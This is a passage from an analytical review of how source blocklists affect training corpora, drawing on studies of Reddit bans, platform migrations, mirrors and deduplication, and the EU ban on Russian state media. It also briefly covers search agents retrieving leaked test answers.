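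The scores also change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 of those prompts, which are halves of sentences from OpenWebText. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, although the text was the same. Scores for threats and severe toxicity changed the most. Scores could also change fairly quickly. When HELM, a public comparison of language models, was about six months old, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

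Hartmann et al. (2026) document that Perspective's maintainers did not always announce updates or give them version numbers. Two corpora's toxicity scores are comparable only if the same version produced both. If Perspective was updated between the two rounds of scoring in 2020, the update could have caused some of the gap.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) later audited ten corpora with a different classifier. They flagged 16.47% of OpenWebText's documents as toxic, which was much higher than the earlier figure and the most of any corpus, compared with 5.75% for C4. They had no access to WebText, so they couldn't check whether it was more toxic than OpenWebText.

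Their figure is eight times as high as the 2.1%, but the two aren't usefully comparable. Elazar and colleagues scored every sentence separately and flagged a document if even one was toxic, so long documents were more likely to be flagged. The median document in OpenWebText has 634 tokens, 2.8 times as many as in C4, and OpenWebText's documents were flagged 2.9 times as often. Length could account for almost all of that difference. When they counted offensive words that don't refer to minorities, they found 458 per million tokens in OpenWebText and 495 in OSCAR, a corpus made from Common Crawl. By that count, pages that Reddit users recommend contain about as much bad language as the web in general, even when no list is used to filter them.

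### What the models wrote

Although WebText measured twice as toxic as OpenWebText, GPT-2 produced toxic text about as often as a model trained partly on OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues compared GPT-2 with CTRL, a 2019 model that learned from OpenWebText among other sources and that users can tell to write in the style of those web pages. They sampled 25 continuations of each sentence opening from each model. With harmless openings, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time and CTRL 50%. With toxic openings, the figures were 88% and 85%.

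This is a loose comparison, since CTRL had 13 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested and was trained on other data as well. The sentence openings also came from OpenWebText, which was part of CTRL's training data. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the apparently more toxic corpus produced a more toxic model.

Choosing text by its content did reduce toxicity. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, and the rate of toxic continuations after harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on the most toxic 2% raised it to 77%. Preventing GPT-2 from writing words on a banned list lowered the rate only from 48% to 43%. These experiments used toxicity scores both to choose the documents and to judge the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but the effect is too large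 to dismiss.

### The missing experiment

To find out what a referrer list does, someone would have to build a corpus twice from the same pool of Reddit links, with and without the list, and keep everything else the same. OpenWebText2, EleutherAI's successor to OpenWebText, was well suited to this. According to EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication*, it records every community whose posts linked to a page, so a researcher can work out which pages a given list would remove. EleutherAI reports that the cleaned version has 17.1 million documents from posts between 2005 and April 2020.

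The researcher could apply one list as it might have looked in December 2017 and another that includes communities banned later, to measure the effect of listing communities late. Some toxic pages would survive because unlisted communities also linked to them, and the researcher could count these directly. The results should include the number of harmful documents as well as their share, and separate rates for documents about particular groups. People should also read a sample from each version, and the researcher could train small models on equal amounts of text from each. Other researchers have tried leaving OpenWebText out of training altogether, but that doesn't show the list's effect because it removes listed and unlisted communities together.

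The experiment has become harder to run. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* describes its copy as defunct because the source data are no longer available. A researcher without another copy would have to download the pages again, and many will be gone. Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page says the scoring service will close on December 31, 2026. After that, the audit can't be repeated with the original tool, but any classifier that stays the same throughout the experiment could score both versions.

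## What do banned communities share and say afterwards?

When Reddit closes a community, the members' accounts stay open, so researchers can compare what the same people posted before and after. Studies that do this come closer than crime research to measuring d, the fraction of excluded harmful material that reappears at sources nobody has banned. Most measure abusive language in comments. Only one examines the links people share, which matter most for a corpus like WebText.

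### The 2015 bans

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a community of over 150,000 subscribers who posted pictures of overweight people to ridicule them. Two months later it banned r/CoonTown, a violently racist community of over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked everything that 22,211 members of the first community and 3,347 members of the second posted on Reddit that year.

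To measure hate speech, the team had a program pick the 100 words most distinctive of each community. They then read sample uses of each word and kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. They also matched every member with a user who had never posted in the banned community but whose account had a similar age, karma score and number of posts. Any change that affected all of Reddit would show up in both groups.

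About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting after the ban, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown the difference was smaller (19% compared with 16%), but 21% of its members deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of their matches. The remaining members posted about as often as one would expect without a ban. Before the ban, they had used far more hate words than their matches. This gap shrank afterwards by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

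Part of that drop is automatic, since the earlier figures include what members wrote inside the banned communities, and the team chose the words because they were typical there. With the full list of 100 words, r/CoonTown's gap shrank by only 59%. Still, if members had kept writing the same way elsewhere on Reddit, the gap would have remained.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also checked the communities where former members at least doubled their posting (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown). They found no significant rise in hate words, either from the newcomers or from people who were already posting. So d was probably well below 1 within Reddit.

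After the ban, users set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but within weeks Reddit had closed them or they had died out. Moderators of other communities may also have become stricter because they feared their communities would be banned next. A list of banned communities would have missed the replacements unless someone kept it updated.

The team found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where successors to both communities continued as before. They concluded that the bans had worked for Reddit but probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful. A builder who takes text only from Reddit would benefit from the bans, but one who starts from a general web crawl might collect the same people's posts from Voat.

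### Hiding a community instead of closing it

When Reddit quarantines a community, it puts the community behind a warning and removes it from search results and shared feeds, but members can still post. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues studied two large cases in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020): r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community quarantined in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, quarantined in June 2019. They compared each with 100 other communities where its members also posted, over six months before and after the quarantine.

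The number of new users fell by 80% in r/TheRedPill and 58% in r/The_Donald. Posting fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but rose by about 4% in r/The_Donald, which was not unusual among the comparison communities. The frequency of misogynistic or racist words did not change significantly in either community.

The quarantines didn't push activity into related communities either. Among the 100 that the team compared with r/The_Donald, posting rose significantly in 9 and fell significantly in 26.

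A quarantine barely changes what existing members write, but it greatly reduces how many people join. A corpus built soon after the quarantine would contain about as much text from r/The_Donald as before, but one built years later might contain less because fewer newcomers had become regular authors.

### What r/The_Donald's members linked to

In February 2020, Reddit further restricted r/The_Donald, removing several moderators and letting only approved users start new threads. Posting stopped within weeks, so the community was already inactive when Reddit banned it in June 2020.

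Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, studied the quarantine and the restriction using more than 15 million posts. They concentrated on 2,239 core users, who had posted in r/The_Donald at least once a week for the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These were only about 1% of the people who posted there during the study, but they wrote more than half of the comments and over a third of the submissions. (A submission starts a thread and often consists of a link. A comment is a reply.)

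Trujillo and Cresci estimated the effects in two ways. An interrupted time series fits one straight line to the daily figures before a moderation step and another to those after it, which shows any jump or change in trend. A Bayesian model uses the earlier trend and weekly pattern to predict what the figures would have been without the step, and the estimated effect is the difference between the prediction and the real figures. They relied on prediction because they could find no similar community to use as a control.

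The quarantine reduced core users' comments inside r/The_Donald by 27% but hardly changed their submissions to other communities (246 a day, compared with a predicted 249). The restriction reduced those submissions much more, to 165 a day, 33% below the predicted 247.

The quality of their news links also got worse. Trujillo and Cresci looked up the outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources for political bias and accuracy. The table covers the core users' links in communities other than r/The_Donald.

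| Share of news links | Before quarantine | Between the two steps | After restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets with low ratings for factual reporting | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Outlets rated "fake" | 37.7% | 42% | 43.3% |
| Right-leaning outlets, among politically biased ones | 51% | 53% | 63% |

After the restriction, these users submitted less, but a larger share of their news links went to unreliable outlets. They made 165 submissions a day, with 75% of their news links going to unreliable outlets, compared with the 247 a day and 72% expected without the restriction. If news links stayed the same proportion of all submissions, that means about 30% fewer links to unreliable outlets and about 40% fewer to better ones.

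This result is mostly good for a builder whose referrer list already included r/The_Donald. Unlisted communities supplied fewer unreliable links from these users than they would have without the restriction, so d was below zero on Reddit by this rough estimate. But a larger fraction of the links these users supplied there was unreliable, and a builder who measured only that fraction would think the restriction had backfired.

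The drop is even larger when links inside r/The_Donald are included. After the quarantine, core users made about 509 submissions a day there and 246 elsewhere. Once posting in r/The_Donald had stopped, they made only 165 a day, all elsewhere, which is a drop of nearly 80%.

It isn't clear why the unreliable share rose. Before the quarantine, 73% of core users' news links inside r/The_Donald went to unreliable outlets, and these users may have begun posting the same kinds of links in other communities. Or the more moderate members may have left, since 25% fewer core users than predicted made submissions on a given day after the restriction.

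These percentages are also weaker evidence than the 33% fall in submissions. Trujillo and Cresci compared the links before and after each step without estimating what would have happened without it. The months after the restriction included the start of the pandemic, the protests over George Floyd's killing and an election campaign, any of which could have changed what people shared. Of the 399,000 submissions that core users made elsewhere, only 49,000 linked to an outlet with a rating.

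The effect on a whole corpus would be tiny. OpenWebText has about 8 million documents, and these 49,000 links accumulated over nearly two years. Many would have missed the three-upvote threshold, because the submissions that core users moved elsewhere after the quarantine attracted few comments. The effect could matter only for a narrow subject on which these users supplied much of the text.

The changes in toxicity were small too. After the restriction, 9.8% of core users' comments outside r/The_Donald were severely toxic, against a predicted 9.5%. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that both the quarantine and the restriction increased toxicity, but their averages support this only for the restriction. After the quarantine, the share of severely toxic comments was lower than predicted both inside r/The_Donald (12.6% against 13.6%) and outside it (9.8% against 10.0%). The share inside rose steadily,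 however, and passed its old level after about six months.

### Moving to a separate website

Some communities leave Reddit together. Members of r/The_Donald set up thedonald.win, and members of r/Incels, a misogynistic community for men who say they cannot find a partner, moved to incels.co after Reddit banned the subreddit in November 2017. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site.

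The researchers report that daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. But these figures measure the sudden drop at the time of the move, and both new sites grew afterwards. A corpus builder would care more about the total amount of text, which fell much less or even rose. The bottom row of the table compares the new site's output with what the community would have posted if its earlier trend had continued, calculated from the straight lines the researchers fitted.

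| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on Reddit, 120 days before | 2,954,705 | 358,053 |
| Posts on the new site, 120 days after | 2,670,797 | 410,903 |
| Sudden change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| New site's posts compared with earlier trend | 74% | 58% |

If all posts were equally harmful, the last row would be a rough estimate of d for the open web, at about 0.7 and 0.6. Both figures are uncertain. Much of the growth on thedonald.win coincided with the George Floyd protests, and without them its figure would probably be closer to 0.5. Other members went to places the researchers did not count, such as the Reddit community r/Braincels, which would raise the true figure. Gaps in the archive of Reddit posts probably make the pre-ban total for r/Incels too low.

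The new sites had far fewer users, but the average user posted more, mainly because the most active members were the most likely to move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people with the same username on r/The_Donald and thedonald.win. On average, these people posted a little over half as much after moving, and the most active quarter posted about a fourth as much as before.

It may have made some of them more hostile, though. Among r/The_Donald posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the toxic share rose by 42% of its earlier average. Individual users who moved also became more toxic, so the change wasn't only due to which users left. In r/Incels, toxicity didn't change significantly.

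If toxicity had risen by 42% across all of thedonald.win, the rise would have roughly cancelled the fall in volume, leaving about as many toxic posts as there would have been without the restriction. That is probably too pessimistic, because posts mentioned the favourite targets less often just after the move and the jump in toxicity shrank over time. But the example shows how a smaller community can still produce nearly as much harmful text.

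A move like this can also make exclusion easier. While r/The_Donald was on Reddit, excluding it with a list of websites meant excluding all of Reddit. Once its members had their own site, a single entry could exclude their posts there. Because such a site contains little else, excluding it removes little harmless text, which makes a backfire less likely. But somebody has to know that the site exists and add it to the list.

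### When people use both sites

Some people post on the new site without leaving Reddit. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2023) asked whether this makes them behave worse on Reddit. They collected the posting histories of about 70,000 former members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a community hostile to transgender people.

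The main comparison covers far fewer users. The researchers found 1,016 former members of r/The_Donald who posted both on Reddit and on the new site, 286 from r/Incels and 176 from r/GenderCritical. They matched each with a former member who posted only on Reddit and was similar on measures such as earlier toxicity and participation in the banned community.

After the closures, Reddit-only users and people who used both sites all became more toxic on Reddit, but the people who used both sites changed more. For r/The_Donald, the toxicity of those who used both sites rose by 68% on average, a net increase of 23% compared with the Reddit-only group. They also moved towards communities similar to the banned one, and the gap between the groups grew week by week.

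The timing supports the idea that the new sites were partly responsible. Most of these people first posted there between 8 and 12 weeks after the closure, and the difference in their behaviour on Reddit began to grow faster after about 8 weeks. But people chose whether to join, so those who were already becoming angrier might have been more likely to do so, and matching on earlier behaviour can't fully rule that out.

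Results for the other two communities were mixed. Russo and colleagues found no evidence that toxicity diverged over time between the two r/Incels groups. They suggest that r/Braincels gave r/Incels members a place to carry on as before. They also found no evidence that former r/GenderCritical members who used both sites moved further towards similar communities, and suggest that few such communities were left because Reddit had closed so many at once.

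A builder who collects Reddit comments would find it hard to exclude these people's posts with a list of communities, because many of the posts are in communities that nobody has banned. A content filter could catch the abusive posts. But the three samples include only about 1,500 of these people, too few to have much effect on a corpus that covers all of Reddit.

### Two thousand bans at once

On 29 June 2020 Reddit announced that it had closed about 2,000 communities, now known as the Great Ban. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compares 16,828 regular members of 15 of the most popular closed communities with a similar number of regular users of large communities that stayed open, such as r/politics and r/worldnews.

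In the seven months after the ban, 15.6% of the banned communities' members posted nothing on Reddit, compared with about 1.8% of the comparison group. Members who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, after allowing for changes across Reddit. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary paper by some of the same researchers, had reported a 6.6% fall, but it had no comparison group. In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed.

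There was no sign that members moved their conversations to other parts of Reddit. Their comments in other communities fell by 32%, compared with 28% for the comparison group. They had written about 2.2 million comments in the banned communities, so continuing those conversations elsewhere should have made their decline smaller than the comparison group's.

However, about 5% of members became much more toxic. The researchers describe this as an increase of more than 70%, but the preliminary paper shows that the percentage is relative to the median member's score before the ban, which was 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cutoff was a rise of 0.1, so someone who went from 0.5 to 0.61 would count, although their score had risen by only about a fifth.

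Some of these increases may be ordinary variation. A person's score can change a lot if they post only a few comments, and the preliminary paper doesn't report how many users of unbanned communities had equally large increases. Cima and colleagues also found that most people in this group didn't become much more active or get much more attention, so their overall impact was probably limited.

The Great Ban looks like a modest success on Reddit, with fewer of the most toxic members and slightly milder comments from most of the rest. These results don't cover what the people who left posted on other sites.

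### When servers block one another

On some social networks, no single company can close a community. The Fediverse consists of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow and reply to one another, mostly through software such as Mastodon. An administrator who objects to another server can block it, which cuts off contact between the two servers but leaves both running.

*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) uses 7,445 publicly listed blocks and about 104 million public posts from April 2021 to May 2022. It compares accounts on the blocked and blocking servers with similar accounts elsewhere.

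A block like this resembles a training-data list more than a Reddit ban does. The blocked server keeps its address and posts, and its users usually get no direct notice of the block, so they have less reason to move than people whose community has disappeared. But blocking does little to clean up a web corpus, since a crawler can visit the blocked server directly. To keep the posts out, a corpus builder would have to apply the administrator's list as well.

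### What carries over to training data

The main benefit of a public ban or quarantine is that fewer people join or stay, so less harmful text gets written. A private training list doesn't change what anyone posts, so its builder doesn't get that benefit.

But public bans also affect what ends up in training corpora, and an old list can miss those effects. After Reddit banned r/CoonTown in 2015, many of its members turned to r/The_Donald, where they more than doubled their posting, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues. OpenAI gathered links for WebText until the end of 2017. A referrer blocklist that named r/CoonTown but not r/The_Donald would have admitted links that former r/CoonTown members shared in r/The_Donald. Nobody has counted how many of the 40,000 WebText documents traced to r/The_Donald came from links those members shared.

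A ban doesn't necessarily remove older material either. Reddit removes a banned community's posts from its own site, but archives keep copies, which is how most of these researchers could study banned communities. A builder who collects links from such an archive will still find the links the community shared before it closed, so a referrer list should cover those as well as later ones.

The research on bans is also a poor guide to how many harmful pages a referrer list would remove, because it mostly measures how rude people's comments are, while a corpus like WebText contains the pages people link to. The tone of a post doesn't reliably show whether the linked page is harmful, since even a polite post can link to a racist article. Trujillo and Cresci come closest to measuring what such a corpus would contain, but they rated news outlets rather than individual pages and studied only one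 community.

Even a builder who wanted to copy Reddit's decisions would struggle, because when Reddit announced the Great Ban, it disguised the names on its published list of the most popular banned communities. Researchers deciphered the names of those with more than 2,000 daily users. Cima and colleagues studied these 15 communities, out of about 2,000 that were banned.

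## Why does text from a listed source survive at other addresses?

Some copies of a listed site's text are older than the list, and others appear because of a ban. The number that reach the final corpus depends largely on when the builder removes duplicates and which copy the deduplication program keeps.

### How copies arise

Archive services store snapshots of web pages. The Wayback Machine makes most of its snapshots with its own crawler, while archive.is makes them when a user asks. Each snapshot has an address on the archive's domain, so a filter that checks only the domain won't connect it with a listed site. A filter that searches the whole address can find the listed site in a Wayback Machine link, which includes the page's original address, but archive.is replaces that address with a five-character code.

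A mirror is a copy of a site or page at another address, often made in case the original was blocked or went offline. Ordinary publishing also produces copies, because many newspapers run the same agency story and aggregators automatically republish articles from other sites. These copies usually have different menus, headers and footers, so a program has to look for near-copies as well as exact ones to find them.

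Quotations and translations are harder to match than full copies. A news report that quotes three paragraphs of a manifesto consists mostly of new text, so a comparison of whole pages treats it as a different document. Ordinary deduplication won't match a machine translation to the original because the two share almost no word sequences.

The owner of a listed site can also register a new domain. A list from 2018 could not have included thedonald.win, which members of r/The_Donald set up later. Mirrors of the Russian broadcaster RT pose the same problem, as does the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network in Common Crawl. Copies can also keep an article in a corpus after its publisher has opted out.

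### What people do when a forum rejects their links

Zannettou, Blackburn and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media*, studied about 21 million archive.is addresses from 2015 to 2017. They also collected links to archive.is and the Wayback Machine shared over 14 months on Reddit, Twitter, 4chan's politics board and Gab, a social network with a reputation for racism. The Wayback Machine's site was the most common source of archive.is snapshots, at 11.8%. Many snapshots were therefore copies of Wayback Machine copies, and a dataset builder who listed only the Wayback Machine would miss them.

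The politics board rejected posts with links to Facebook or to 8chan, another message board, so users linked to copies on archive.is instead. Archive links made up all references to 8chan and 96% of those to Facebook, compared with 14% for CNN and 1% for Twitter.

The first two percentages are high partly because the board rejected nearly every other kind of link. They don't show how many users gave up instead of finding a snapshot, so they can't be used to estimate d. Facebook and 8chan also supplied only several hundred archive.is links each, under 2% and about 1% of those on the board.

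Moderators of r/The_Donald encouraged the practice. A bot removed links to 23 news sites that the community considered hostile to Trump and told users to post a snapshot instead. Zannettou and colleagues found about 13,000 of these notices. The moderators apparently wanted to deprive the sites of advertising revenue, so they had no objection to the articles staying in circulation.

This is evidence about what users did, not about what any training corpus contains, but it suggests how snapshots could get into a corpus like WebText, which OpenAI built from Reddit links of the same period. About 24% of the archive.is links on Reddit came from r/The_Donald. Bots posted 44% of Reddit's archive.is links, and most bot posts scored 1 or less, so many of these links would not have met WebText's threshold of 3.

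Snapshots can also outlast the original pages. When Zannettou and colleagues checked the pages behind the archive.is snapshots in October 2017, 12% were no longer available, so a later crawler could have found only the copies of those pages.

### How much of a corpus is copied

Much of the duplication in Common Crawl comes from repeated visits to the same address. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of web pages paired across languages, started with 169.4 billion documents from 68 snapshots. Keeping one version per address cut that by 83%, to 29.6 billion. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a similar drop in a collection of state-media articles, where the number in English fell from 79 million to 21 million. These repeats don't weaken a website list, because it removes every version at a listed address.

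Corpus builders rarely count copies at other addresses separately. Some of the near-copies that the *Olmo 3* team removed came from different domains, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The amount of copying also varies greatly between collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a project on Armenian language models, removed 22.4% of 5.8 million Armenian news documents as near-copies. The same procedure removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. Some of the Armenian copies may have been repeats within one outlet. But if many came from outlets reprinting one another, listing one outlet would leave much of its text in the corpus.

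The best evidence from an actual training corpus concerns Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with two sets of articles. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles that other research had traced to government scripts, and the second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

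More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, shared long word sequences with these articles. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a builder who banned all those domains would still have kept about 2.7 million matching documents. The match rate was up to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

The 12% could be too low if the researchers' register of government and news sites was incomplete. A match also doesn't mean the whole page is propaganda, because the page may quote a scripted article or share a source with it. Waight and colleagues suggest that news outlets outside China spread some of the text by quoting it. The result shows how little of this material a list of the obvious sources would remove, but it doesn't show that such a list backfires, because nobody had applied one to this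 corpus.

### List first or deduplicate first

Suppose an article appears on a listed site and two unlisted mirrors, and deduplication identifies all three as copies. The table shows how many copies remain under different procedures.

| Procedure | Copies left |
|---|---|
| Deduplicate without a list | 1 |
| Apply the list, then deduplicate | 1 |
| Deduplicate and keep the listed copy, then apply the list | 0 |
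| Deduplicate and keep a mirror, then apply the list | 1 |
| Remove the whole group if any copy is on a listed site | 0 |

If the builder applies the list before deduplicating, the article stays in the data under a mirror's address. If the builder deduplicates first and the program picks which copy to keep at random, the list has a one-in-three chance of removing an article with two mirrors, and a one-in-ten chance with nine.

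Programs usually choose which copy to keep by a rule, though. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes keeping documents from curated collections over those from Common Crawl, and newer documents over older ones. If the listed site has closed, its mirrors will probably have later crawl dates. Deduplicating by date before applying the list would then discard the one copy that the list could have caught.

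RefinedWeb and *Olmo 3* apply the list first. *Olmo 3* then removes exact copies across the whole pool, so if a listed page has an exact mirror at an unlisted address, its text stays in unless a later filter removes it.

RefinedWeb works differently because Penedo and colleagues couldn't compare all the pages at once, so they divided the crawl into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately. They expected large groups of duplicates to appear in every part, where the program would thin them out. But if pages fall into the parts at random, there is a 97% chance that three copies of an article land in three different parts. All three then survive deduplication, and the list reduces them to two, so the text stays in the corpus. The team also dropped addresses that they had already kept from an earlier part, but this only removes repeat visits to the same page, not copies at other addresses.

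Other builders deduplicate each crawl separately. *From Data to Device* does this after applying its list, so a mirror that stays online can contribute one copy per crawl. FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, also deduplicates within crawls. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, FineWeb's developers found that models trained on data deduplicated across all crawls performed worse. This gives builders a reason to keep more copies of text, including text from listed sites.

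The order of deduplication and filtering matters much less for content filters, because near-copies should get nearly the same decision. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes near-copies before applying its rules and classifiers. This avoids checking the same text repeatedly, and the remaining copy still has to pass the filters.

Blocking a site's address doesn't remove copies of its text on other sites. Penedo and colleagues write that RefinedWeb contains nothing from Wikipedia because they blocked its domain, but many other sites copy Wikipedia articles, and the block didn't cover those. A billion-parameter model trained on RefinedWeb predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as one trained on The Pile, a corpus that includes Wikipedia (0.66 bits per byte against 0.64, where lower is better). Copies on other sites may partly explain the small gap, though a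 model can also learn to predict encyclopedic prose from similar writing.

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides tables covering the web addresses in RefinedWeb, C4 and CulturaX. A researcher could search these tables for known Wikipedia mirrors, but finding unknown mirrors would require comparing the text.

### Removing every copy

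A builder can avoid the problem of order by recording which pages are copies of one another and removing the whole group if any member is on a listed site. This catches unlisted mirrors, but it can also delete a lot of harmless text, because listed sites copy from others too. If an extremist site reprints a news agency's report on an election, the builder also loses the copy from every newspaper that ran it. A newspaper page that reproduces a politician's speech in full could be removed for the same reason.

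The risk grows if the program matches passages instead of whole pages. RefinedWeb's second round of deduplication looks for identical runs of more than 50 tokens, which is only a few sentences. A builder who removed every page that shared such a run with a listed site would also remove news reports that quote extremists to explain or criticise them.

Passage matching can also backfire slightly when the builder applies the list first. *Olmo 3* describes a method that keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, and says that earlier methods did not. Suppose one of those earlier methods would find a passage on a listed site and in one news report, and cut it from both. If the builder has already removed the listed site, the passage in the news report has no duplicate, so it stays in the corpus.

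This probably matters little in RefinedWeb, because two pages would have only a 1% chance of landing in the same part. The surviving text would also be a quotation in a news report, which many builders would be happy to keep.

### Test answers that survive a block

Developers face a similar problem when they test AI agents that can search the web. An agent may find the test's answers online, so developers block sites that host them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in one difficult test, the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Users other than the test's makers had uploaded some of these copies with the answers included.

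Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the affected questions in the three tests by about 15%, so the block helped. But on two of the tests, the agents' overall scores stayed far above their scores without search. Han and colleagues conclude that papers, blogs and mirrors may also have leaked answers. They can't tell how much, because the web also contains legitimate information that helps agents answer.

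A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked directly for medical test questions and their answers on the pages that agents visited. People often repost these questions on forums and exam-preparation sites. The study's main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on one older test. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test. Some reposts listed the answer options in a different order, so a search for exact copies would miss them.

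Extending a list can help once somebody finds the leaks. After finding that its blocklist had missed some leaked answers, Anthropic added addresses to it and reran the affected questions.

These studies examine what agents find while searching, not what models learned in training. But a builder who blocks Hugging Face to keep test answers out of a corpus faces the same reposts. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web search found the correct answer to 25.3% of 513 questions from a popular general-knowledge test, though some of the pages it found may have contained the fact without the question.

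Limiting an agent to approved sources avoids most reposts, but not leaks from the approved sources themselves. Valyu, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, seems to search a restricted set of sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. It visited no pages with leaked answers for the same 100 questions on which Gemini's rate was 60%. But on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles, Valyu's rate was 78%.

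## What happened when the European Union banned Russian state media?

In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned two Russian state broadcasters, RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik. Researchers have since tracked the broadcasters' material across internet providers, social media, web archives and chatbots. This makes the ban an unusually well-documented case of a public exclusion list whose targets had good reason to evade it.

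After the ban, pro-Russian posting on Twitter fell for at least two weeks, and links to the two outlets in fringe Facebook groups collapsed. The ban did much less to keep the material off the web. Most of the sanctioned sites remain reachable in much of the EU, and Common Crawl has kept collecting articles from RT and from sites that republish Russian state media. But there is no evidence so far that the ban increased people's exposure.

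### A ban without a list of addresses

The ban covered television, satellite, cable, internet providers and social media. According to *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026), the EU adopted the legal basis on 1 March and put the ban into force the next day. An EU court upheld the ban that July as a proportionate restriction on free expression.

The sanctions name the banned outlets, but *Holding the line* (2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that neither the sanctions nor the European Commission's online tracker lists specific domains. Internet providers have to work out which sites to block, as would anyone turning the ban into a list of sources to exclude from training data.

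On 4 March, within days of the ban, RT published a guide to reaching its site despite the block, and its social media accounts announced mirror sites. *Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) later found 45 addresses for RT and Sputnik alone, including a mirror of RT's English site under a different name.

By June 2025 the sanctions covered 26 media organisations. ISD's analysts linked 58 domains to them and tested each one through the three largest internet providers in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Providers blocked only 247 of the 1,044 attempts, so 76% got through.

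Enforcement varied widely among the 18 providers. Each German provider blocked between 25 and 33 of the domains, and each French one blocked between 14 and 28. One Italian provider blocked more than two-thirds, while the other two blocked none. Slovak providers blocked none because Slovakia's legal power to block sites had expired in 2022. Half of the 18 providers blocked RT's main site, but only one blocked Sputnik's main English site.

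Even a working block is easy to get around. Internet providers usually block a site by refusing to look up its address, but many devices use a lookup service run by another company. When ISD sent five requests for one Russian news site through a German provider, the provider's own lookup service blocked three. A Russian company's service handled the other two and let them through.

Most of the sites never had to move, so these failures are not examples of displacement. They are also weak evidence about crawlers, because a block by a European internet provider doesn't affect a crawler that runs elsewhere. The ban did not remove RT from the web, so a builder can't rely on it to keep RT out of training data.

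### What people posted on Twitter

The best evidence on how people responded comes from a study of Twitter whose main conclusions reversed between drafts. Both versions compare users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy with users in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where RT and Sputnik were still available on Twitter. The comparison covers only two weeks, because the UK introduced its own ban on 18 March.

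The first draft of *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) used 775,616 English tweets about the war from 133,276 users. The team scored each tweet by whether its language was closer to that of Russian or Ukrainian government accounts. After the ban, pro-Russian slant fell by 63.1% of its earlier average among users who had interacted with RT or Sputnik, and by 17.3% among other users.

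Those percentages make the effect look larger than it was. The scale has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both groups were already slightly on the Ukrainian side before the ban, at −0.068 and −0.199. The estimated effects were −0.043 and −0.034, which are both tiny and nearly equal. The percentages differ mainly because the groups started at different points.

The ban's effect on slant may have disappeared by the second week, or it may only have weakened. The draft concluded that slant returned to its earlier level within two weeks, but the estimated effect on users who had interacted with the outlets was still about two-thirds as large in the second week as in the first, with a margin of error that included zero. The team also suggested, cautiously because the group was small, that the most active suppliers of pro-Russian tweets had posted more after the ban.

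Even if the effect did disappear, slant would just have returned to what it would have been without the ban. The ban would have backfired only if slant had risen above that level, and the draft found no such rise among users as a whole.

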